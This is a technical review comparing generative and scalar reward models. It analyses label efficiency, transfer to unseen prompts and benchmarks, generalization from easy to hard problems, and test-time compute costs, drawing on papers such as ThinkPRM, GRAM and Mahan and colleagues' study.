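The baseline started from the same base model and trained on 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 or all 98,000 solutions in PRM800K. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find errors in solutions to hard mathematics problems. On this benchmark, ThinkPRM with 8,000 labels beat the baseline with 712,000 by up to 8 points of F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. The label-equivalence ratio for step-level labels is therefore above 89. The experiment can't give an upper limit because the baseline had already used all of PRM800K.

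The paper calls this baseline discriminative, but it doesn't seem to have a scalar head. According to the appendix, it learned to predict the token "+" after a correct step and "−" after an incorrect one. That makes it a direct verifier, so both curves show results for next-token verifiers. The experiment supports having a verifier write out its reasoning instead of giving only a verdict, but it provides little evidence about whether verdict tokens work better than scalar heads.

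ThinkPRM also had much of its accuracy before it was trained on any labels. The next table shows F1 on two parts of ProcessBench for the base models with only a prompt and after training on the 1,000 assessments. Random verdicts would score 39.1 and 32.7 on the two parts.

| Base model | OlympiadBench, prompt only | OlympiadBench, trained | OmniMath, prompt only | OmniMath, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
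| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 55.5 | 73.2 |

The smallest model gains about 70 points, but before training it failed to give a usable verdict more than half the time because it looped, ran out of tokens or tried to solve the problem itself. After training it failed in about 2% of cases, so part of what it learned was to finish an assessment and state a verdict.

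Prompting the 14-billion-parameter model to find the first wrong step before giving a verdict recovers much of the gain from training, raising its scores from 72.8 and 67.8 to 77.7 and 76.6. With that prompt, training adds about 9 points rather than the 14 to 18 in the table. If the full 8-point lead over the baseline applies to the average of these two parts, the baseline scored about 78 or 79. The same base model averaged 77 with the better prompt and no labels.

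### Physics and code

The researchers trained ThinkPRM only on mathematics, but also used it for Best-of-N selection in physics and programming. It beat the baseline trained on all of PRM800K by 8 points on the physics questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Math-PRM, another process reward model trained on a large number of step-level labels, also performed poorly on code.

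The tests were small, with 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems. The physics result also depends on the number of candidates, because the baseline's accuracy dropped sharply when it had to choose among 32.

The baseline also trained on far more mathematics than ThinkPRM, 98,000 solutions compared with 1,000, and long training on one subject can weaken a model on others. When the researchers trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 assessments, it improved on mathematics but lost some accuracy in other fields. Some of its better transfer may therefore come from light training, which a scalar model could also have. To separate the effects of training amount and verifier type, the researchers would have to compare both verifiers on physics and code after the same amount of training.

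ThinkPRM needs fewer labels, but it also uses more compute at test time. It can generate up to 8,192 tokens about each solution, while the baseline generates no reasoning.

### Small budgets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make more use of each label, because one label rewards several assessments of the same pair. A developer can therefore replace some annotation with computation.

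Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, trained both kinds of reward model for text, images and video. They trained their Bradley-Terry model on all 317,000 preference pairs in their dataset. They trained their reasoning verifier, Omni-RewardModel-R1, with reinforcement learning on only 3% of those pairs, about 10,000.

Jin and colleagues trained each model on only one amount of data, so the real saving in labels may be smaller than the apparent 30-fold. If the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy levels off early, it might have done nearly as well with 10,000 pairs. They built the verifier because the scalar model's scores come without an explanation, not to measure label efficiency.

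Comparisons between separately developed systems are even harder to interpret. RM-R1, a reasoning verifier trained with reinforcement learning, scores much higher on RM-Bench than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The results by subject, which Wang and colleagues collected for *GRAM-R²*, suggest why. The last row is their own 8-billion-parameter scalar model, trained on a million labels.

| Model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
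|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 (14B, reasoning verifier) | 71.8 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 94.1 | 81.5 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B, scalar) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Scalar baseline for GRAM-R² (8B) | 70.2 | 78.3 | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |

RM-R1's lead over Skywork-Reward is almost entirely in mathematics and code. It is 2 points ahead in chat and slightly behind in safety. RM-R1 is larger and started from a model already trained to reason, which probably explains much of its 30-point lead in mathematics. The other scalar model matches RM-R1 on code but is 10 points worse than Skywork-Reward on safety, so training data also affects the scores a great deal.

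Even if RM-R1 used fewer labels than a scalar reward model, we couldn't attribute the difference to its generative form, because RM-R1 also learned from written reasons, which a count of preference labels leaves out. We couldn't do so for J1 or DeepSeek-GRM either, two other verifiers trained with reinforcement learning, because each has its own base model and training data. The number of labels each used was enough for that system, but we can't infer from it how many a scalar model would have needed in its place.

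### What the base model already knows

An instruction-tuned language model can compare two answers before it is trained on any of the developer's preference labels. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GRAM that had completed only the first stage of training, which uses no preference labels, and added a short cue to make it answer A or B. They describe its accuracy as comparable to the full model's, both in ranking answers and in adapting to a new task.

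This ability seems to come from what the base model can already do. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that a language model's accuracy as a judge is closely related to its reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and code. A stronger base model therefore makes a generative verifier look more label-efficient, even with the same training method.

A scalar model can start from the same base model as a generative verifier, but its new output layer has to learn from labels which features of an answer should raise the score. A generative verifier can express a judgement before it is trained on any labels. This is a real advantage for a developer with a few thousand labels, but it should shrink as labels accumulate, because the scalar model's output layer has to learn only once how to turn the base model's knowledge into a score.

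A learning curve for a generative verifier should therefore start at zero labels, with the best available prompt. For ThinkPRM's 14-billion-parameter model, the curve would start at an average F1 of 77 and reach 86.5 after 8,000 labels. For a fair comparison, a scalar model should get the same head start. It could train on the prompted base model's verdicts on a large set of unlabelled pairs before using any human labels.

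## With the same data and base model, which kind transfers better to unseen prompts?

Generative verifiers transfer better in the two comparisons that come closest to holding everything else fixed. On RewardBench, direct verifiers beat Bradley-Terry models trained from the same base model on the same labels by roughly 4 to 6 points, and a reasoning verifier beat them by more. On test data from the same source as the training data, the Bradley-Terry models did as well or better. However, much of the reasoning verifier's lead comes from ability that the base model already had and the Bradley-Terry model lost.

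Mahan and colleagues ran the more detailed of the two comparisons. They trained each kind of model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once on UltraFeedback and once on UltraInteract, whose pairs come from multi-step solutions to mathematics, code and logic problems. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on RewardBench. Besides the Bradley-Terry model and the two kinds of verifier, they included PairRM, a scalar model that reads both answers together. They also prompted the base model, without further training, to judge the pairs both with and without a written assessment.

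### Assessments that the verifier writes for itself

The reasoning verifier learns from its own assessments, a method that Mahan and colleagues adapted from STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), published in 2022. They split the training pairs into three equal parts, each with about 20,000 pairs for UltraFeedback. The base model assesses the first part and trains on the results. The updated model then repeats the process on the second part, and then on the third.

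The SFT version, which is trained only on assessments with the right verdict, got 67.4% of held-out pairs right after three rounds on UltraFeedback, while the base model got 67.8% with only a prompt. SFT brought no improvement, probably because the model was imitating text it would have written anyway and some of those assessments had reached the right verdict by luck.

The DPO version also learns from the failed assessments. Its loss depends on how far training has changed the probability of a successful assessment compared with that of a failed one. If Δ is the logarithm of an assessment's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the frozen copy, the loss is

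$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta_{\text{right}} - \Delta_{\text{wrong}})}}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so both values of Δ are zero and the loss is 0.69. Once the successful assessment is twice as likely as it was at the start and the failed one half as likely, the two values differ by 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22. The model therefore learns which patterns in its assessments lead to wrong verdicts, which imitation alone can't teach it. This version, the reasoning verifier in the results below, reached 73.9% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

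### Results on held-out pairs and on RewardBench

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For models that write assessments, each verdict is the majority vote of 32 assessments. Dashes mark scores that Mahan and colleagues don't state in their text.

| Model | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench Reasoning after UltraInteract | Other parts after UltraInteract |
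|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted for a verdict only | 52.3 | 60.6 | – | – | – |
| Base model, prompted to write an assessment | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 73 to 74 | – | About 94 | Below 50 | – |
| Direct verifier | 73 to 74 | 78.9 | – | 70.8 | – |
| Reasoning verifier | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the three trained models perform about equally well on held-out pairs. On RewardBench, the reasoning verifier scores highest, 3 points above the direct verifier. Most of that difference comes from the Safety part, where the reasoning verifier scores 91.0% and PairRM, the best of the models without written reasoning, scores 81.8%. The direct verifier is therefore at least 9.2 points behind on Safety, which accounts for at least 2.3 of the 3 points because each part counts for a quarter of the average. The two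 verifiers perform about equally well on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning.

The results are more extreme after training on UltraInteract. The Bradley-Terry model beats the reasoning verifier by about 4 points on held-out pairs but does worse than guessing on RewardBench's Reasoning part, although both test sets consist of mathematics and code. To score below chance, it must have learned to prefer some feature, perhaps a certain length or layout, that accompanies correct solutions in UltraInteract but faulty ones in RewardBench. The plain scalar model of Ye and colleagues had a similar problem, ranking three quarters of the easy chat pairs in the wrong order.

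The Bradley-Terry model had learned UltraInteract very well, so undertraining doesn't explain the failure. Its training settings might still have been poor for transfer. Mahan and colleagues used the same learning rate for the Bradley-Terry model, the direct verifier and the DPO version, and the same settings on both datasets. The Bradley-Terry model has a new output layer to train, so its best settings may well be different.

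### How large is the lead over Bradley-Terry?

Mahan and colleagues report in their abstract that the verifier outperforms Bradley-Terry models by 10 to 45% on out-of-distribution tasks. These figures are relative gains, not percentage points. The abstract also puts the verifier 9 to 31% ahead of the prompted base model in-distribution, which matches the relative gains in the table, where the verifier scores 73.9 against 67.8 (9% more) and 90.2 against 68.8 (31% more). The other ranges in the abstract also fit this reading.

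The missing Bradley-Terry scores can be estimated from these relative leads. After the third round of training on UltraFeedback, the reasoning verifier scored 82.6% on RewardBench overall (the 81.9% in the table matches the second round). A relative lead of 10% puts the Bradley-Terry model at about 75%, or about 7.5 percentage points lower. After training on UltraInteract, the verifier scored 79.2%, and a relative lead of 45% puts the Bradley-Terry model at about 55%, or about 25 points lower. Both estimates come from rounded ratios, but the first is plausible because a Bradley-Terry model of this size, which Wang and colleagues trained on other data for their work on GRAM, scored 74.1%.

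The direct verifier's 78.9% is about 4 points above the Bradley-Terry model's score after training on UltraFeedback. This gap is the experiment's best estimate of what the verdict token contributes without written reasoning. The direct verifier also beat PairRM, which reads both answers at once, as the direct verifier does. This helps rule out side-by-side comparison as the reason for its lead over the Bradley-Terry model, which reads one answer at a time.

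### Ability kept and ability gained

The larger of the two leads is weak evidence of what the verifier learned, because most of it existed before training. The base model scored 77.8% on RewardBench when it wrote assessments. Training on UltraInteract raised this by 1.4 points, to 79.2%, while the Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs ended at about 55%. The base model therefore accounts for about 23 of the 25 points. With UltraFeedback, it accounts for just under 3 of the 7.5 points, and training added just under 5.

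The UltraInteract total also combines a gain on one part with a loss on the others. The verifier scored 87.2% on Reasoning, the part closest to the training data, up from 76.6% for the untrained model. On the other three parts, the score fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. To judge chat answers or refusals, a developer would have done slightly better to prompt the original model than to train it as a verifier on mathematics and code.

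A developer choosing between trained models doesn't need to know whether a verifier kept an ability or gained it, because the verdicts are better either way. The distinction matters for the claim that generative verifiers *generalize* better from preference labels. On prompts unlike UltraInteract, training on the labels didn't help the reasoning verifier, and its advantage was that training harmed it less. A fair test of transfer therefore compares the trained verifier with both the untrained model, given a good prompt, and a scalar model.

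Retention explains less of the direct verifier's result. The base model scored only 60.6% on RewardBench when it had to answer without writing anything, and training on UltraFeedback raised this to 78.9%. The untrained model already scored close to that when it wrote assessments, so the labels may have taught it to reach in one token the verdicts that had previously required long reasoning. After training on UltraInteract, however, the direct verifier scored 70.8% on Reasoning, almost 6 points below the untrained model with written assessments.

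An example from Mahan and colleagues suggests what the preference labels add. A user asks for two species that live in the ocean. One answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained model picks the second answer because it is more detailed. The trained verifier also mentions the extra detail, but it picks the first answer because the user asked for two species.

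### The effect of 32 votes

The reasoning verifier's scores depend on the vote. After three rounds on UltraFeedback, the model gets 82.6% on RewardBench with the vote but 79.2% with a single assessment per pair, only 0.3 points above the direct verifier, which writes no reasoning. The vote improves transfer accuracy on RewardBench by 3.4 points, but in-distribution accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs by only 1.5.

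After training on UltraInteract, the model scores 74.4% on RewardBench with a single assessment and almost 5 points more with voting. The paper gives two scores for the untrained model, 75.2% and 77.8%, and the lower one is probably for a single assessment. If so, training slightly lowered the accuracy of single assessments, and the trained model scores higher, by 1.4 points, only when both models use voting.

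With a single assessment instead of a vote, the verifier still scores about 4 points above the estimated Bradley-Terry score after training on UltraFeedback, and about 20 points above it after training on UltraInteract. Voting therefore doesn't explain the lead over scalar models, although it explains nearly all of what written reasoning added to a verdict token after training on UltraFeedback. Getting those 3 points requires generating 32 texts per comparison.

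### When someone else writes the reasoning

Mahan and colleagues also trained reasoning verifiers on explanations from other sources. In the rationalizer variant, the explanations come from a model that was told which answer won. In two other variants, GPT-4 or Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes the explanations for the first round, and the verifier writes its own for the next two rounds. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on UltraFeedback.

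| Source of the assessments | Held-out pairs, round 3 | RewardBench, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier, with DPO | 73.6 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| The verifier, with SFT | 67.4 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| The rationalizer | 73.2 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4, then the verifier | 71.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then the verifier | 69.6 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 |

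The rationalizer variant matches DPO on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench it scores 13 points below DPO and 8 points below the untrained model. More training on UltraInteract raises its accuracy on held-out pairs from 85.1% to 90.8% over three rounds but lowers its RewardBench accuracy from 68.6% to 58.2%, not far above the Bradley-Terry model's. Writing an assessment before the verdict is therefore not enough to make a verifier transfer to unseen prompts.

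Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations are unlike anything the base model would write. The verifier learns to produce them for familiar prompts, but on new ones it writes something different from what it was trained to write. The GPT-4 results fit this account, since the verifier did badly after the round of training on GPT-4's assessments and recovered once it was trained on its own assessments.

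The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model don't fit this explanation. After a round of training on that model's assessments, the verifier scored 77.1% on RewardBench, as high as after a round on its own assessments. It lost almost 14 points in the next two rounds, when it wrote its own assessments. The rationalizer variant also had a learning rate 20 times that of the other variants, which would change the base model much more and could by itself have erased abilities that RewardBench tests. A run with the rationalizer's explanations and the lower learning rate would separate the effect of the explanations from that of the learning rate.

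### The comparison behind GRAM

In Wang and colleagues' comparison at 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, the Bradley-Terry model did better on 1,000 held-out pairs, but the direct verifier did better on RewardBench. They attribute the RewardBench result to overfitting in the Bradley-Terry model and call it preliminary.

GRAM's main experiment repeats the comparison with 400,000 pairs and both of its base models, which have 8 and 3 billion parameters. It adds a second out-of-distribution test, HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Several baselines include a technique meant to improve transfer. Freezing keeps some of the base model's parameters fixed, and regularization adds a text-prediction loss to the scalar model. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

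| Model | Held-out, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | HHH, 8B | Held-out, 3B | RewardBench, 3B | HHH, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with freezing | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with regularization | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Direct verifier | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
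| Direct verifier with freezing | 65.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 63.7 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Direct verifier with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 66.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

The plain direct verifier beats the plain Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench by 5.9 points at 8 billion parameters and by 6.0 at 3 billion. At 8 billion, it leads by 4.7 to 7.9 points on every part of the benchmark, so the overall lead doesn't come from a single kind of prompt. At 3 billion, its lead ranges from 1.3 points on Chat to 10 on Reasoning.

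The order reverses on held-out pairs, where the Bradley-Terry model leads by 2.5 and 3.0 points. With only 1,000 test pairs, each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so either lead alone could be due to chance. The RewardBench averages have a standard error of slightly under 1 point, so the 6-point leads there are much less likely to be due to chance. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test pairs. They leave out variation between training runs, which the table can't show because it gives one score per model.

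HHH-Alignment gives weaker support. The direct verifier leads by 4.3 points with the larger base model, but by only 1.1 points with the smaller one. With the smaller model, its lead comes entirely from the honesty questions, while the Bradley-Terry model is better at judging harmlessness (79.8% to 75.5%) and slightly better at judging helpfulness.

Regularizing the larger scalar model closes more than half of its gap to the plain direct verifier on RewardBench and nearly all of the gap on HHH-Alignment. It also gives the best held-out score of any model at that size. On the smaller base model, the same technique lowers all three scores. A comparison with a plain Bradley-Terry model can therefore overstate the advantage of verdict tokens, although no scalar model in the table matches the plain direct verifier on RewardBench.

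GRAM has the best out-of-distribution scores. Wang and colleagues report that on RewardBench it beats the Bradley-Terry baseline by 11.0 points and the plain direct verifier, which lacks GRAM's first stage of training and its label smoothing, by 5.1 points. A smoothing value of 0.01 gave the best held-out accuracy, 71.9%, but they chose 0.1, partly because it did better on RewardBench. GRAM's 85.1% on RewardBench is therefore slightly optimistic as a measure of transfer to unseen prompts. The plain direct verifier doesn't use label smoothing, so this doesn't affect its 6-point lead over the Bradley-Terry baseline.

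Wang and colleagues checked the result with Best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval 2, a set of user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 244 answers per prompt, and each reward model picked one. Two other scalar models then scored the picks, one trained on Unified-Feedback, like the models under test, and the other on AlpacaFarm, preference data that matches the new prompts more closely. The Bradley-Terry model's picks scored well with the Unified-Feedback scorer but worse with the AlpacaFarm scorer, which gave higher scores to the direct verifier's picks. A bias shared among generative models can't explain those higher scores, because the AlpacaFarm scorer is itself a scalar model. With more than about 50 candidates, the AlpacaFarm scores fell for all the baselines' picks and held up better for GRAM's.

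### Later comparisons

The belief that Bradley-Terry models transfer poorly is now common enough that some papers treat it as a premise. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites these models' sensitivity to the size and coverage of the training data as a weakness, and offers verifiers with longer reasoning as a remedy. Experiments that compare the two kinds using the same labels and base model are much rarer.

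In the million-label comparison for GRAM-R², the direct verifier scored 3.2 points higher. This extends the result to another test set and more data, though not to an independent laboratory. Ankner and colleagues also held the labels and base models fixed and got gains from critiques, which suggests that written reasoning can help even when a scalar head produces the score.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes both kinds of model, but they start from different base models, which could account for a difference in accuracy between them. The Bradley-Terry models start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers first tried to train a reasoning verifier from that model too, with reinforcement learning, but succeeded only after switching to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a smaller model already trained to reason before it answers. Their failed first attempt shows that a generative verifier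 can be harder to train than a Bradley-Terry model from the same base model.

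## Do verifiers trained on easy problems transfer to harder ones?

Reasoning verifiers trained on easy problems can pick out correct solutions to harder ones, and in most tests they do this better than scalar models trained on the same labels. But their lead is small where both scores are listed, and achieving it takes a lot of computation at test time. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on short word lists and grade-school mathematics, then used them for Best-of-N selection on longer lists and on high-school and college mathematics.

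### Longer lists and harder mathematics

In the word-list experiments, a model either joins the last letters of the words in a list or sorts the words alphabetically. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on lists of two to four words, then tested them on lists of six words for the letter task and five for sorting. Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, generated the answers and was also the base model for the verifiers.

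For these tasks, a computer program wrote the training assessments, so they contain no mistakes. To check a sorted list, an assessment compares each word with the next one and ends with No if any two are in the wrong order. A three-word list needs two comparisons and a five-word list needs four. The reasoning verifier can therefore handle a longer list by repeating the step it learned, while a scalar model has to judge the whole list in one pass. This probably explains why the reasoning verifier did almost as well as a perfect verifier would have.

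Zhang and colleagues trained their mathematics verifiers on about 7,200 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions to each, or at most about 230,000 labelled solutions. Labelling took little effort because a program compared each final answer with the known one. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions, and the verifiers started from Gemma2-9B. The harder tests were MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and four mathematics sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects.

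The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Dashes mark scores that Zhang and colleagues plot without listing the values.

| Test | One answer, no verifier | Best-of-N, scalar model | Best-of-N, reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer word lists | 5 | – | 45.3 |
| GSM8K (same source as training) | 73 | – | 93.4 |
| MATH | 28 | – | 44.6 |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
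| MMLU high-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| MMLU college mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| MMLU abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The largest gains in the table are measured against a single answer, and a scalar model achieves most of them too. Its gain is about 95% of the reasoning verifier's on the two easier MMLU sections, and 64% and 78% on the two harder ones. A scalar model trained only on grade-school problems therefore also transfers to harder mathematics.

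The reasoning verifier's margin over the scalar model grows from 0.5 points on elementary mathematics to 3.5 on abstract algebra. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it generalizes better to harder problems. However, the scalar model also makes more errors on harder tests, which leaves more room for improvement. The reasoning verifier makes about 5% fewer errors than the scalar model on the two easier sections and about 7% fewer on the two harder ones, so its relative advantage hardly changes. The two harder sections also have only 100 questions each, so a 3-point margin is about three questions.

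The evidence from MATH is stronger. The reasoning verifier outperforms the scalar model at every level of difficulty and needs only a fraction of the candidates to match it. In one example, a solution simplifies −1 + 3(*x* − 8)/2 to 3*x*/2 − 23/2, when the last term should be 13. The scalar model gives this solution a score of 0.827. The reasoning verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, redoes the algebra in at least some of its assessments and finds the error. Its average score is 0.438, which is only slightly towards No, compared with an almost certain 0.0015 on the grade-school streaming problem.

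### Most of the gain comes with written reasoning

The scalar baseline is a cross-entropy classifier, so these results don't show how a Bradley-Terry model would transfer. Zhang and colleagues had the data to train one, since 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem make 256 possible pairs. It might have done better in this test because the Bradley-Terry loss compares solutions to the same problem, as Best-of-N selection does, whereas a classifier also has to learn how likely a solution is to be correct across problems of different difficulty.

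They tuned the classifier carefully, trying six learning rates and several settings for weight decay and dropout, which both limit overfitting. The lowest learning rate worked best, so an even lower one might have improved the baseline further.

The direct verifier did about as well as the scalar baseline or slightly better, but it had the advantage of also being trained to write correct solutions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the solution-writing term from the loss, both direct and reasoning verifiers became less accurate. Training on the verdict token therefore contributed little, if anything, on its own.

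This differs from the results on RewardBench, where direct verifiers led Bradley-Terry models by roughly 4 to 6 points. The better-tuned baseline may be one reason. Another may be that the direct verifiers in those experiments compared two answers side by side, while here they judged one solution at a time.

Most of the gain therefore came with written reasoning, and the quality of that reasoning depended on information beyond the labels. Verifiers did much better when Gemini was given a reference solution while writing the assessments used to train them. Training on several assessments of each solution also helped, probably because errors in the assessments partly cancelled out.

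The verifiers did more than copy Gemini's ability to judge solutions. When prompted to assess the candidates without a reference solution, Gemini did worse than the trained Gemma verifiers, even with 32 assessments per candidate. On the word lists, the untrained Gemma-2B, prompted as a judge, did worse than the reasoning verifier trained from it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the untrained Gemma models judge mathematics solutions, so for mathematics we can't separate what the verifiers learned from what their base models could already do.

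### What 32 assessments cost

On MATH, the reasoning verifier matched the scalar model's Best-of-32 result with only five candidate solutions, 6.4 times fewer. Zhang and colleagues call this sample efficiency, but it saves no training labels, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to write assessments. The reasoning verifier wrote 32 assessments of each candidate, or 160 in total.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a simple formula for the full cost. If one model writes *S* solutions and *V* assessments of each, and an assessment is λ times as long as a solution, the cost is

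$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where one unit is the cost of writing one solution. Their trained verifier writes up to 2,048 tokens per assessment, and their solutions have up to 1,024 tokens, so λ is 2. The formula has no term for a scalar model, but reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. A scalar model of the same size therefore adds about one unit per solution.

| Method | Candidates | Assessments of each | Cost of writing candidates | Cost of scoring | Total |
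|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 32 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Reasoning verifier | 32 | 1 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Reasoning verifier | 32 | 32 | 32 | 2,048 | 2,080 |
| Reasoning verifier | 5 | 32 | 5 | 320 | 325 |

At these lengths, scoring 32 candidates with 32 assessments each takes 64 times as much computation as scoring them with one scalar pass each. Even with only five candidates, the reasoning verifier uses five times as much total computation as the scalar model does with 32. Using fewer candidates would reduce total computation only if writing each solution took about 11 times as much computation as in this example. That could happen when a very large model writes the solutions and a small one checks them.

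A single assessment per candidate takes much less compute, and on MMLU college mathematics it was enough to beat the scalar model. The saving in candidates is also smaller under weighted self-consistency, which adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. On MATH, the reasoning verifier then needed 2.5 times fewer candidates than the scalar model, compared with 6.4 times fewer when the verifier alone guided the choice.

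### Reasoning verifiers against a simple vote

Singhi and colleagues compared reasoning verifiers with self-consistency, which picks the most common final answer among the candidate solutions and needs no verifier. Their verifier matched self-consistency with a quarter as many candidate solutions, but at equal total compute, self-consistency did better until the budget was large.

In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 solutions per problem, and a version of the same model trained on GPT-4o's assessments checked each solution up to 32 times. The table shows this experiment and five others. Two of its columns give the reasoning verifier's compute as a multiple of self-consistency's.

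| Model | Test | Compute to match self-consistency | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond | – | 2.5% | 256× |
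| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The verifier was trained only on MATH, so its result on AIME 2024, a more advanced competition, tests transfer to harder problems. Using the verifier almost doubled the share of problems solved. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model solves few of them, so the increase may come from a handful of problems.

Within MATH, the verifier also helped most on the hardest problems, where it solved up to 30% more than self-consistency. This makes sense because self-consistency fails when the most common answer is wrong, which happens more often on hard problems. A good verifier can still select a correct answer that appears only once or twice among the samples.

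The other gains were also measured on small test sets. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, so if the gains are in percentage points, 3.8% is about five problems and 2.5% is one or two questions. All the models show the same pattern, so the general conclusion is more reliable than any single row.

They also worked out how best to divide a growing compute budget, *C*, between sampling solutions and assessing each one. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best number of solutions grows as *C*^0.57 and the best number of assessments per solution as *C*^0.39. With ten times the budget, a developer should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and assess each one about 2.5 times as often. The trained Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt.

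### A small Bradley-Terry model at equal compute

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests a scalar model, which Singhi and colleagues didn't do. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 11,400 mathematics problems, each with ten solutions by different models. The loss compares every correct solution to a problem with every incorrect one, so a problem with four correct and six incorrect solutions provides 24 comparisons.

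DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B generated the candidates for the tests. The table shows percentage accuracy with 32 candidates per problem. LiveBench Math is another set of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of biology, physics and chemistry questions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no verifier | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Self-consistency | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
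| Best-of-32 with the scalar model | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the scalar model does worse than self-consistency on all three mathematics tests. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that one wrong solution gets a very high score. Pessimistic verification reduces this risk by penalizing rare answers. If *n* of the *N* candidates give the same answer, that answer's score is

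$$\text{mean verifier score} - 0.5 \times \frac{\ln N}{n + 1}$$

Suppose 20 of 32 candidates agree on an answer with a mean score of 0.6, while a single candidate gives another answer with a score of 0.95. Best-of-N selection would choose the second answer. Pessimistic verification would subtract penalties of 0.08 from the first score and 0.87 from the second, leaving 0.52 and 0.08, so it would choose the first answer.

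This scalar model was trained only on mathematics, so the GPQA column shows some transfer. Pessimistic verification gains 2.1 points over self-consistency on GPQA, nearly as much as the 2.5 points on AIME 2025. Montgomery and colleagues didn't run a reasoning verifier on GPQA, so the result doesn't show which kind of verifier transfers better.

One comparison on AIME 2025 tested a scalar model against Heimdall, a reasoning verifier with 32 billion parameters. Generating 32 candidate solutions took 1,434 seconds on one GPU. Scoring them took 1.7 seconds with the scalar model and 3,424 seconds with Heimdall, which assessed each candidate twice. Given the same total time, the scalar model with a hybrid method was more accurate for budgets of up to 22.5 minutes, and Heimdall was more accurate for longer ones.

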